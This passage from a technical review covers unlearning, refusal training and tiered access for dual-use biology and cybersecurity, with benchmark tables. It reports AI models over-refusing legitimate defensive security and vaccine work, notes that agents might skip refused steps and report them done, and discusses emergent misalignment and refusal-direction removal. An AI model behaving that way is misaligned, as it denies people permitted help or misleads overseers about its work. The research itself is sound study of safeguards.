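The instructions were to write questions that matched the hazardous ones in technical depth and style but would not be useful to an attacker. In biology, that meant asking how a molecule acts, how a virus evolved or how a diagnostic test works, while leaving out protocols for producing or enhancing a pathogen. In cybersecurity, it meant asking why a weakness exists or how defenders detect an attack, while leaving out working exploit code.

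Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Zephyr and on Llama 3 8B. Three of the methods have come up already: RMU, NPO and erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains a model to write as if it knew little about the subject. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model for comparison. OrthoGrad removes from each forgetting step the part that overlaps with gradients from retained text. These are the biology results, in percent:

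| Model and method | Hazardous questions | All of MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, unmodified | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |
| Llama 3, unmodified | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
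| RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |

Zephyr after RMU is the clearest case. It lost 51 points on the boundary questions but only about one point on MMLU and about three in school and college biology, so even a biology exam was too coarse to reveal the problem. Li and colleagues released this model themselves and had found little wrong with it on their broad exam.

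The results look worse when measured as the share of above-chance accuracy lost. With RMU, Zephyr lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and 70% on the safe ones. With ELM, it lost 96% on both. In all ten biology results, the two shares are within 14 percentage points of each other. By this measure, the methods did similar damage to accuracy on hazardous and safe questions about the same topics.

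The cybersecurity results were no better. ELM lowered Llama 3's score by 6 points on MMLU and by 59 on the boundary questions. In six of the ten cybersecurity results, the model lost a larger share of its margin on the safe questions than on the hazardous ones. OrthoGrad on Llama 3 was the most selective, removing 86% of the hazardous margin and 56% of the safe one, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 19 points.

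### How much weight the boundary scores can bear

With only 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is easily precise enough to detect a 51-point fall, but not to rank two methods that score 36% and 38%.

The near-perfect scores before unlearning are more of a concern. Llama 3 got all 100 biology questions right, which are supposed to need a doctorate, but only 74.7% in school and college biology. Language models often write wrong answers that are easy to rule out, so the unmodified models may have needed less expertise than the questions seem to demand. The drop in scores is still damage, since the models lost the ability to answer harmless questions they had answered before. But we can't tell from it how much help a vaccine laboratory would lose on a hard problem.

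A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. For biology, the team relied on three language models, including the one that had written the questions. The damage was severe in both domains, so faulty biology questions are unlikely to explain the result.

The scores also depend on tuning. RMU lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by 20 points in the biology run and 37 in the cybersecurity run, compared with one or two points in the original three models. A model that has lost that much general ability will do badly on any test, so its boundary score is weak evidence about precision. Diamant and colleagues tuned some of the methods themselves, choosing the settings that best combined a low score on the hazardous questions with a high one on MMLU, but they downloaded most of the Zephyr models ready-made. Nobody tuned these methods to do well on the boundary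 questions, and some might do better if tuned that way.

### Damage by distance, and damage within a pair

RippleBench gives a different picture of the area around the target. Rinberg and colleagues had a language model reduce the hazardous biology questions to 584 topics and ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic. They generated about 353,000 questions from these articles. For the topic of influenza B, the first ten or so articles cover other influenza viruses, those ranked around 250 to 500 cover general biomedicine, and those beyond 500 are mostly unrelated.

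All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 did the most damage close to the target. With ELM, accuracy rose smoothly with distance from the target, while two other methods caused large losses at every distance. Accuracy with ELM dropped sharply early in unlearning and then partly recovered, while accuracy with RMU kept falling. A developer who stops when the target score is lowest could therefore get very different collateral damage from the two methods.

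Surprisingly, performance fell far less on even the closest topics than on the original hazardous questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying ideas. This seems to conflict with WMDP++, in which performance fell almost as much on the closest safe questions as on the hazardous ones.

The way the questions were written may explain much of the difference. GPT-5.2 wrote the WMDP++ questions to match the style and depth of the hazardous ones, whereas RippleBench asks about facts from encyclopaedia articles. If a method reacts partly to text that sounds like an expert discussing pathogens, it will lower accuracy more on WMDP++. RippleBench's nearest articles can also be unrelated to the hazardous topic. The closest match to Agent Orange, the herbicide, was a music album of the same name, and questions about albums will raise the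 average score. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because RMU also reduced two models to guessing on MMLU's ordinary virology questions.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, compare harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. They built 2,583 pairs of requests and answers covering 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. They started from a collection of harmful requests and answers and had GPT-5 write a harmless counterpart to each, with an answer of similar length and structure. They trained a model on both the harmful and harmless examples, then tried to make it unlearn only the harmful ones.

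The main score is contextual separation, the usefulness of the model's answers to harmless requests minus the harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones, so a method can't score well by making the model bad at everything. Across four methods and four models, scores stayed well below the score of a model that had learned only the harmless half.

Gradient ascent can damage a model's harmless answers even when it is combined with ordinary training on them. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method cut the overlap between the model's answers and the harmful reference answers from 0.59 to 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. It also cut the overlap with the harmless reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12. The model had scored 0.39 on the harmless answers before it was trained on either set, so unlearning also removed some of the ability it had before the experiment.

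Kale and Harris found that separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. Rinberg and colleagues found almost the opposite for factual knowledge. Both could be right, because a model's earlier safety training has more effect on how it answers a harmful request than on whether it knows a fact about influenza.

Diamant and colleagues describe another benchmark, BLUR, which combines a question the model should have forgotten with one it should still answer in the same prompt. Real requests can be like this. A biologist might mention a dangerous strain while asking how to store a vaccine, and a model that breaks down when the strain is named would fail to answer the storage question.

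### Retain sets from close to the boundary

Putting the adjacent skills in the retain set should reduce this damage, but the retain sets that Li and colleagues collected do not reach the category's boundary. They removed papers from the biology set if they matched keywords for the hazardous topics, which would probably exclude a good deal of vaccine virology. They built the cybersecurity set from searches on topics such as databases and web development, so it would have little on defending a network. These sets would therefore protect the skills that general biologists and programmers use better than the skills closest to the target.

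Retain text closer to the removed category gives more protection but slows forgetting, as the one-step calculation with vaccine papers showed. Li and colleagues found that similar retain text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. Protecting close neighbours has helped, but only to a limited extent, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Gradient ascent failed in *ConceptGuard* even though the retain set held a harmless counterpart to every harmful answer, so a close retain set is not enough if the unlearning method is crude.

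Developers should hold back some adjacent topics for testing. If the retain set includes papers on measles and polio vaccines, the test could include questions about rotavirus vaccines, because Dolgova and Stich's analysis suggests that protection may not extend to new examples. Developers should also use boundary questions as well as a broad exam to choose settings such as α in RMU. They should measure final results on a fresh set of boundary questions, because the model will have been tuned to the first set.

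### Editing only what harmless text doesn't use

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses harmless text as a hard limit on how the weights can change. The method, from October 2026, works in four steps:

1. Run harmless requests from just outside the category through the model, and record the activity h that enters each weight matrix to be edited. Ronchetti used 2,076 from *ConceptGuard*.
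2. Find the few directions that account for most of this activity, usually 95% of its squared size. Call the matrix of these directions V.
3. Build the projector P = I − VVᵀ, which removes any activity along those directions and leaves the rest.
4. Unlearn as usual, but replace every change ΔW to a weight matrix with ΔW·P.

If h lies entirely along the protected directions, P·h is zero, so the edit has no effect on it. Suppose harmless requests produce activity only along the first of two axes, and a hazardous request produces (0.9, 0.4). The projector turns this into (0, 0.4), which has about a sixth of the original squared length. The edit can use only that part to detect the hazardous request, and the part shrinks as hazardous and harmless activity overlap more.

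Ronchetti found that 95% of the harmless activity took up about 8% of the dimensions in the attention layers chosen for editing, which left a fair amount of room for the edit. These layers are in the last quarter of each model. But the protected share grows as the harmless text becomes more varied. At other points in the models, it rose from 4% of the dimensions with 10 requests to 27% with 500. A developer who wants to protect all of legitimate virology would probably need to reserve many more dimensions than a small sample suggests.

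The main version of the method runs gradient ascent on hacking text from the WMDP forget set, with the projector in place. Ronchetti tried it on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentages before and after unlearning.

| Model | Hazardous cybersecurity questions | All of MMLU | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5 → 3.9 |
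| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 23.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0 → 66.9 |

The method made Qwen much less likely to help with harmful requests but hardly changed its knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges this and suggests that the edit strengthens refusals the model had already learned. That would explain why the edit had no effect on SmolLM3, which almost never refused before the edit. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, about 77% of its margin above chance, and it also lost 73% of its margin on MMLU.

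Ronchetti also reports "boundary accuracy" of nearly 100% on harmless requests, but this does not show that the method solves the problem WMDP++ exposed. Boundary accuracy measures only whether the model complied, so an answer full of mistakes scores the same as a correct one. All four models already scored at least 99.6% before unlearning. On Qwen, a control version without the projector lost nothing on this measure either, so the experiment gives no evidence that the projector protected harmless skills.

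The projector needs modest computing resources in the attention layers and far more elsewhere, because the wider layers need 4 to 25 times as much memory. Collecting harmless requests that match the hazard is probably the larger practical burden. Only about 12% of the *ConceptGuard* pairs carry the cybersecurity label, though cybersecurity was the subject Ronchetti tried to remove. The paper doesn't compare the method with RMU or NPO. Running all three on the WMDP++ cybersecurity questions would be a better test, because a model has to answer those correctly.

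## Refusal training: how refusal spreads to harmless requests

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, while refusal training only teaches the model when to decline. The training examples of requests to refuse and to answer usually don't include reasons, so the model has to infer what the refused requests have in common.

Several refusal rules may fit the same training examples. Suppose the refused examples all ask how to make a virus more dangerous, and the answered ones ask for recipes, poems and help with spreadsheets. "Refuse requests to enhance a pathogen" fits every example, but so do "refuse anything about viruses" and "refuse technical biology". A vaccine technician would get no help under either of the broader rules. The developer wrote neither of those, and may not find out which rule the model follows until someone complains. Adding an answered question about the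 measles vaccine would rule out a refusal of everything about viruses, but the model could still refuse questions about every other virus.

Refusal training changes how a model replies, so the model keeps its knowledge of the subject. An attacker may have time to look for a way around the refusals, but a technician with a failing culture will probably give up.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

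Two older tests made over-refusal easy to measure. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill weeds, with similar prompts that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers 450 prompts and 81 models, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer tells the best models apart. OR-Bench has one set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and another of toxic prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page puts the full collection at about 80,000 prompts.

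Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests in tests of this kind. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of them, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card. The older Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

Models that over-refuse less sometimes comply with more harmful requests. Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.8% of harmful requests, compared with 99.3% for Opus 4.6, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The tradeoff isn't inevitable,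 since Opus 5 combined less over-refusal with a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests.

These low rates cover only the model's own refusals, across many sensitive subjects. Blocks by an external classifier can be far more common. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one general index to a weaker model, while another tester recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

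In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest index, a safety score that combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless requests about the same type of harm, with more weight on the refusals. It also doesn't settle the dual-use cases, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. A model could therefore score well and still refuse most of a vaccine laboratory's requests.

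### Why correct examples can still teach over-refusal

One remedy is to add harmless requests that sound risky to the training set, each with a helpful answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues tried this in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), using three older models that had already had safety training. They used 200 harmful requests with refusals, plus 200 plainly harmless requests and 100 borderline ones, all with answers. The table shows the percentage of new borderline requests that each model answered before and after this training.

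| Test | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 70 → 81 | 80 → 90 | 75 → 90 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 62 → 58 | 26 → 66 | 20 → 59 |
| OKTest | 64 → 75 | 76 → 92 | 72 → 94 |
| CoCoNot | 77 → 81 | 72 → 88 | 68 → 85 |

The smaller Llama model went from answering about a quarter of the hard OR-Bench requests to two thirds, while its MMLU score barely changed (46.8% to 47.0%). Five hundred examples could hardly have taught it the subjects of all those questions, so it presumably had the knowledge already.

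The training helped, but all three models still refused at least a third of the hard set, and Gemma refused slightly more of it than before. Chen, Hao and colleagues trace this to the gradients. For a borderline request x, they compare the probability p of a refusal with that of a helpful answer:

m = ln p(refusal | x) − ln p(answer | x)

A higher m means a stronger preference for refusing. Let g_h be the average gradient from the harmful examples. Let g_refuse be the gradient that x would produce if the developer paired it with a refusal, and g_answer the gradient it produces with its correct answer. One step of size s on the harmful examples changes m by about

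s(g_refuse·g_h − g_answer·g_h)

So the refused examples push a borderline request towards refusal whenever their gradient overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_answer, and the team found this greater overlap with g_refuse. Refusals of different requests use much the same words, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients from the borderline examples are more scattered.

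Suppose the two dot products are 0.5 and 0.2, and s is 0.01. Each step then raises m by 0.003. If the gradients didn't change, 500 steps would raise m by 1.5, which would multiply the ratio of the refusal's probability to the answer's by about 4.5. Training on borderline examples lowers m, but in this training set the harmful examples outnumbered them two to one.

Chen, Hao and colleagues also plotted the models' internal activity. Harmful and borderline requests formed separate groups in some middle layers and overlapped more in later ones. The models may therefore detect the difference and then fail to use it, though a plot that flattens high-dimensional data is weak evidence for that.

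The remedy has two parts. The first removes the components of each borderline example's gradient that lie along the ten main directions of the refusal gradients, so that training the model to answer doesn't also strengthen refusal. The second trains the model to keep harmful and borderline requests apart in its last layer. With both parts, the smaller Llama model answered 77% of the hard OR-Bench set, compared with 72% using only the first and 69% using only the second. Its scores on tests of harmful requests stayed about the same. This is an improvement, but the model still left nearly a quarter of the harmless requests unanswered.

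### Requests from people defending a network

Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests had a legitimate purpose, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

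The team tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2% but varied widely by task.

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

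The highest figure is the strangest, because hardening a system is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. The models never refused log analysis, which may be because it shares little vocabulary with attacking.

These rates need some care because the team detected refusals by matching phrases and also counted vague advice that avoided useful details. The models are also old, and current ones may do much better. But the variation between tasks is a good reason not to rely on an average. A company that used these models mostly to read logs would see no problem, while one that used them to examine malware would have about a third of its requests refused.

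A person can reword a refused request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about software agents working alone, since an agent might skip the refused step and report that it had finished.

### Keywords or meaning

The simplest explanation is that the models react to alarming words. They refused 30.5% of the requests that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest.

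Those words can't account for most of the refusals, though. Given an overall refusal rate of 12.2%, the two percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained a listed term. These requests produced roughly one in eight of the refusals.

Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict refusals from different kinds of information. They scored each predictor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

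| Information the predictor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| An embedding of the request | 0.827 |
| Which model received it | 0.623 |
| Listed terms and claims of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of defensive task | 0.569 |

Embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, so the first row suggests that closeness in meaning predicts refusal much better than keywords do. Refused requests also clustered. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% for an answered one.

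The comparison is somewhat biased against keywords, because a feature missing from 95% of the requests can't rank most of them, however strong its effect when present. Embeddings also reflect subject and style, not only meaning. Students under attack may have sent nearly the same question several times, which would produce some clustering by itself. Still, the main conclusion seems right, because the models refused so many requests that contained none of the listed terms.

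It is less clear what the models treat as "close to harmful." Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models learned a region of meaning around harmful content and refuse much of what falls inside it. They did not measure how far the requests were from harmful training examples, and they acknowledge that what defines the boundary is an open question. If they are right, replacing "exploit" with a milder word would help a defender only if it also changed what the request seemed to be about.

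The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as those saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove these statements, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused much of the difference. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often invent one. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a listed term and a claim of authorisation deserves little weight, because the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

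A model that reacts to a stated purpose in this way can't apply a definition by consequence well, because such a definition depends on what the user plans to do. But simply training models to believe stated purposes would be unsafe, because the text of a request can't show whether its author works in a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and treats this as a fault.

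### Refusal in models trained on filtered text

A developer might filter the target out of pretraining and then train the model to refuse questions about it. This might fail because a model that has never read about a subject could have trouble recognising it. Earlier research found a similar problem with toxic language: models that had read less of it were worse at identifying it and harder to train to refuse.

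Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal but follow ordinary instructions. They tested each model on new examples of both and repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Pretraining text | Refusal of health questions | Refusal of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
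| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly higher than for ordinary instructions | Nearly as high as for health questions |

Token removal therefore made the boundary easier to teach, while document filtering led to the worst over-refusal in the experiment. Training the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence gave similar results.

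Their explanation is that refusal training was easy for the filtered models. A model that has never learned to predict medical words only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxic language, because a model will have been trained on most of the same words in harmless sentences.

This could also explain the trouble with document filtering, although Rathi and Radford did not test this directly. Their document filter left in a good deal of medical text on pages about other topics, so that model would have been partly familiar with medicine.

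The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity, and the results fit the explanation. The probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A model that has learned little about either subject seems to represent both in much the same way, as unfamiliar material.

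The model's refusals are then likely to follow the same boundary as the filter. If a developer filters out all virology, refusal training probably won't teach the model to refuse questions about weapons while answering questions about vaccines. The loss may be small in practice, because such a model could say little useful about vaccines anyway.

The result may not apply to a target like pathogen enhancement, which has less distinctive vocabulary than medicine. If a developer filtered out only the text about enhancement, the same words would still appear in harmless papers in the training data, as happens with toxic language. Rathi and Radford's explanation implies that refusal might then be harder to confine to the target.

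### One refusal direction or several

Researchers can also look for the boundary inside the model. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity could control refusal. Adding activity along that direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing that activity made it answer harmful ones. If this direction alone controlled refusal, a developer could make a model more or less cautious in general, but not about one subject at a time.

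*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and one consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The categories had clearly different directions. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, where a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

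Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused almost everything. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. The team also found a core of internal features common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to particular kinds.

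Removing a direction was a little more selective. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing harmless requests, and most safety refusals disappeared too. They still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so safety refusals are at least partly separate from refusals of requests the models can't fulfill. Two safety categories would probably be harder to separate this way, because their directions were more alike.

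This kind of adjustment resembles moving a classifier's threshold. It changes how often the model refuses without improving its ability to distinguish a vaccine question from a weapons question.

### When less refusal in one area means less in others

If different kinds of refusal share a core, reducing refusal in one area should reduce it elsewhere. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that it often does. They lowered refusal in one of two areas, cybersecurity or general safety, and measured the effect on several others. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused before and after.

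| Area tested | Mistral 7B, cybersecurity changed | Mistral 7B, safety changed | Qwen 7B, cybersecurity changed | Qwen 7B, safety changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 → 6 | 67 → 10 | 93 → 10 | 93 → 13 |
| Safety | 94 → 64 | 94 → 37 | 98 → 91 | 98 → 18 |
| Bias | 97 → 95 | 97 → 40 | 100 → 95 | 100 → 62 |
| Privacy | 28 → 28 | 28 → 10 | 32 → 32 | 32 → 25 |

Lowering refusal on safety reduced refusal on cybersecurity almost as much as targeting cybersecurity did. But lowering refusal on cybersecurity had a much smaller effect on safety, especially in Qwen, and hardly any on bias or privacy.

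The areas overlapped inside the model in the same pattern. In Mistral, before any change, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activity from safety requests, while the direction for safety overlapped broadly with every other area. Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that measuring this overlap could help predict where a change will spread. This is reasonable, but two starting areas are too few to show how reliable the prediction would be.

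The "safety" category may have had wider side effects partly because it covered many kinds of harmful request, while cybersecurity was a narrower subject. But the two also differ in other ways.

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.1 points in these four runs, so the models' general knowledge was nearly unchanged even though their refusal rates changed greatly. The small drop is less surprising because the team had avoided versions that lost much accuracy. Training on refusals from the affected areas restored much of the lost refusal behavior, but not all of it. In Mistral, the refusal rate on cybersecurity returned to its old level, while the rate on bias recovered only from 40% to 57%.

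Changes in refusal can also reduce over-refusal. After the safety change, Qwen's rate of refusing harmless XSTest prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. This improvement isn't worth having, because the model also stopped refusing most of the harmful requests.

### Whether behaviour spreads by subject or by task

Developers usually define refused categories by subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, but a model may generalise along different lines. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. Their paper, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, investigates whether the misbehaviour follows the subject of the training examples or the task.

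They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they trained a model on misaligned answers and tested it on all 12. A language model graded the replies, and they counted those that were coherent but clearly unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

The misbehaviour spread more across subjects than across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others too. Misbehaviour also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. The team saw the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could vary the similarity of subjects and tasks separately. In that language, misbehaviour also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well.

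Repairing the models depended much less on the subject and task of the training examples. Training on good answers from almost any combination of the two brought the misbehaviour close to zero, even when neither matched the original examples.

Askin and colleagues measured misaligned answers, not capability or refusal, so their results can't show what a model has lost the ability to do. But if refusal spreads the way those answers did, teaching a model not to troubleshoot dangerous virus cultures might make it less willing to troubleshoot a brewer's yeast, yet still willing to explain how viruses evolve. A developer who tested only other questions about viruses would miss that. A similar grid of subjects and tasks, with harmless requests in every cell, would show which way the refusals had spread.

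## Sorting dual-use biology and cybersecurity requests into tiers

With a single boundary, a model can only answer a request or refuse it, so a vaccine technician gets the same reply as an attacker whenever their questions look alike. A second boundary creates a middle tier between requests the model answers for anyone and requests it always refuses. The model handles requests in this tier with limits or only for users whose identity the AI company has checked. The technician's question about weakened measles virus could go in the middle tier, and the model would answer it once the company had verified the vaccine plant.

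Tiers suit safeguards that act on each request, such as refusal training and external classifiers. They are less suited to data filtering, which removes the same text for every user.

### BioTIER's three tiers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for biology and supplies 542 test prompts. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and developed the tiers with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and kept only those that passed three rounds of consensus review. Several AI companies helped pay for the work but had no say in the tiers.

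| Tier | What it covers | Who should get an answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | Obtaining dangerous pathogens, getting around biosecurity checks, judging an engineered organism's pandemic potential | Nobody, except researchers checking that the removal worked | 249 |
| Dual-use research of concern | General virus engineering, measuring how much virus a sample holds, growing a virus through repeated transfers | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them | 149 |
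| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and general facts about pathogens, vaccines and the history of biological weapons | Everyone | 144 |

The tiers sort requests by a mix of subject, task and consequence, so one virus can appear in all three tiers depending on what the user wants to know. A student's general question about how influenza spreads would probably get an answer, while laboratory details for reconstructing the 1918 strain belong to the middle tier. A technician working with measles would probably need verification, because measuring virus and repeatedly transferring it are both middle-tier topics. The top tier covers equipment for spreading biological agents, but an engineer who asks about a crop sprayer without mentioning an agent would give a labeller little reason to put the question there.

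A separate tag marks the 174 prompts about pathogens and toxins on government control lists. A company could use this tag to withhold answers to these prompts even from verified scientists.

### How 52 models scored

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. A reply counted as an answer if it contained what the user asked for, even with warnings. The team tested the models as a member of the public would use them, so the correct response to prompts in both upper tiers was a refusal. The table shows some of the first-run results.

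| Model | Upper-tier prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% to 100% |

Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and over-refusal was mainly a problem for the strictest Claude models. Their refusals clustered in ten themes that the team had placed close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, which make up 60 of the 144 harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 harmless prompts, so if all of those were in the ten themes, it refused more than half of the prompts there. The average refusal rate across all harmless prompts doesn't show this concentration, just as an average MMLU score doesn't show where unlearning did its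 damage.

One top-tier theme, whose name the team withholds, accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four strictest models made on upper-tier prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A likely reason is that the developers' own categories don't include the theme, in which case a stricter threshold wouldn't help much.

Scores like these go out of date quickly. When the team repeated the test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on upper-tier prompts was 28 percentage points higher than it had been weeks earlier. GPT-5.5's rate was 15 points lower and Grok 4.20's was 12 points lower. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two points. The Gemini result is good evidence that a company can make a model refuse many more dangerous prompts while still answering nearly as many harmless ones, though the test had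 only 144 prompts.

One company's tiers offer limited protection when other companies have no tiers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 upper-tier prompts. The test did not score answer quality, though, and a permissive but weaker model may give worse answers.

### How much of biology needs refusing

Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biology could help cause a catastrophe, so a company can refuse that fraction and leave the rest open. They point out that very few of the tens of millions of papers in biomedicine concern topics like engineering a pandemic agent. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram rather than a count. The benchmark doesn't show how small the fraction is either, because the team deliberately put 46% of its prompts in the top tier.

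EleutherAI's classifier, at its strictest setting, flagged under 1% of the documents in a general pretraining collection, which gives the argument some outside support. The share within biology alone would be higher, but the argument is probably right about biology as a whole.

The argument that restrictions affect only a tiny fraction of biology is less reassuring for a vaccine laboratory, where people measure and transfer viruses every day and that fraction can be a large part of one person's job. The argument therefore supports a narrow top tier, but it doesn't settle how wide the middle tier should be, which determines how much checking the laboratory has to go through.

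### Why a refusal rate misranks models

Many comparisons of safeguards report only how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show why this can rank models incorrectly. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same protein-design task but use different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses one from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the tightest controls.

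They compare models by Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A perfect separation scores 1. These are six of the 19 models, from May 2026:

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
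| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |

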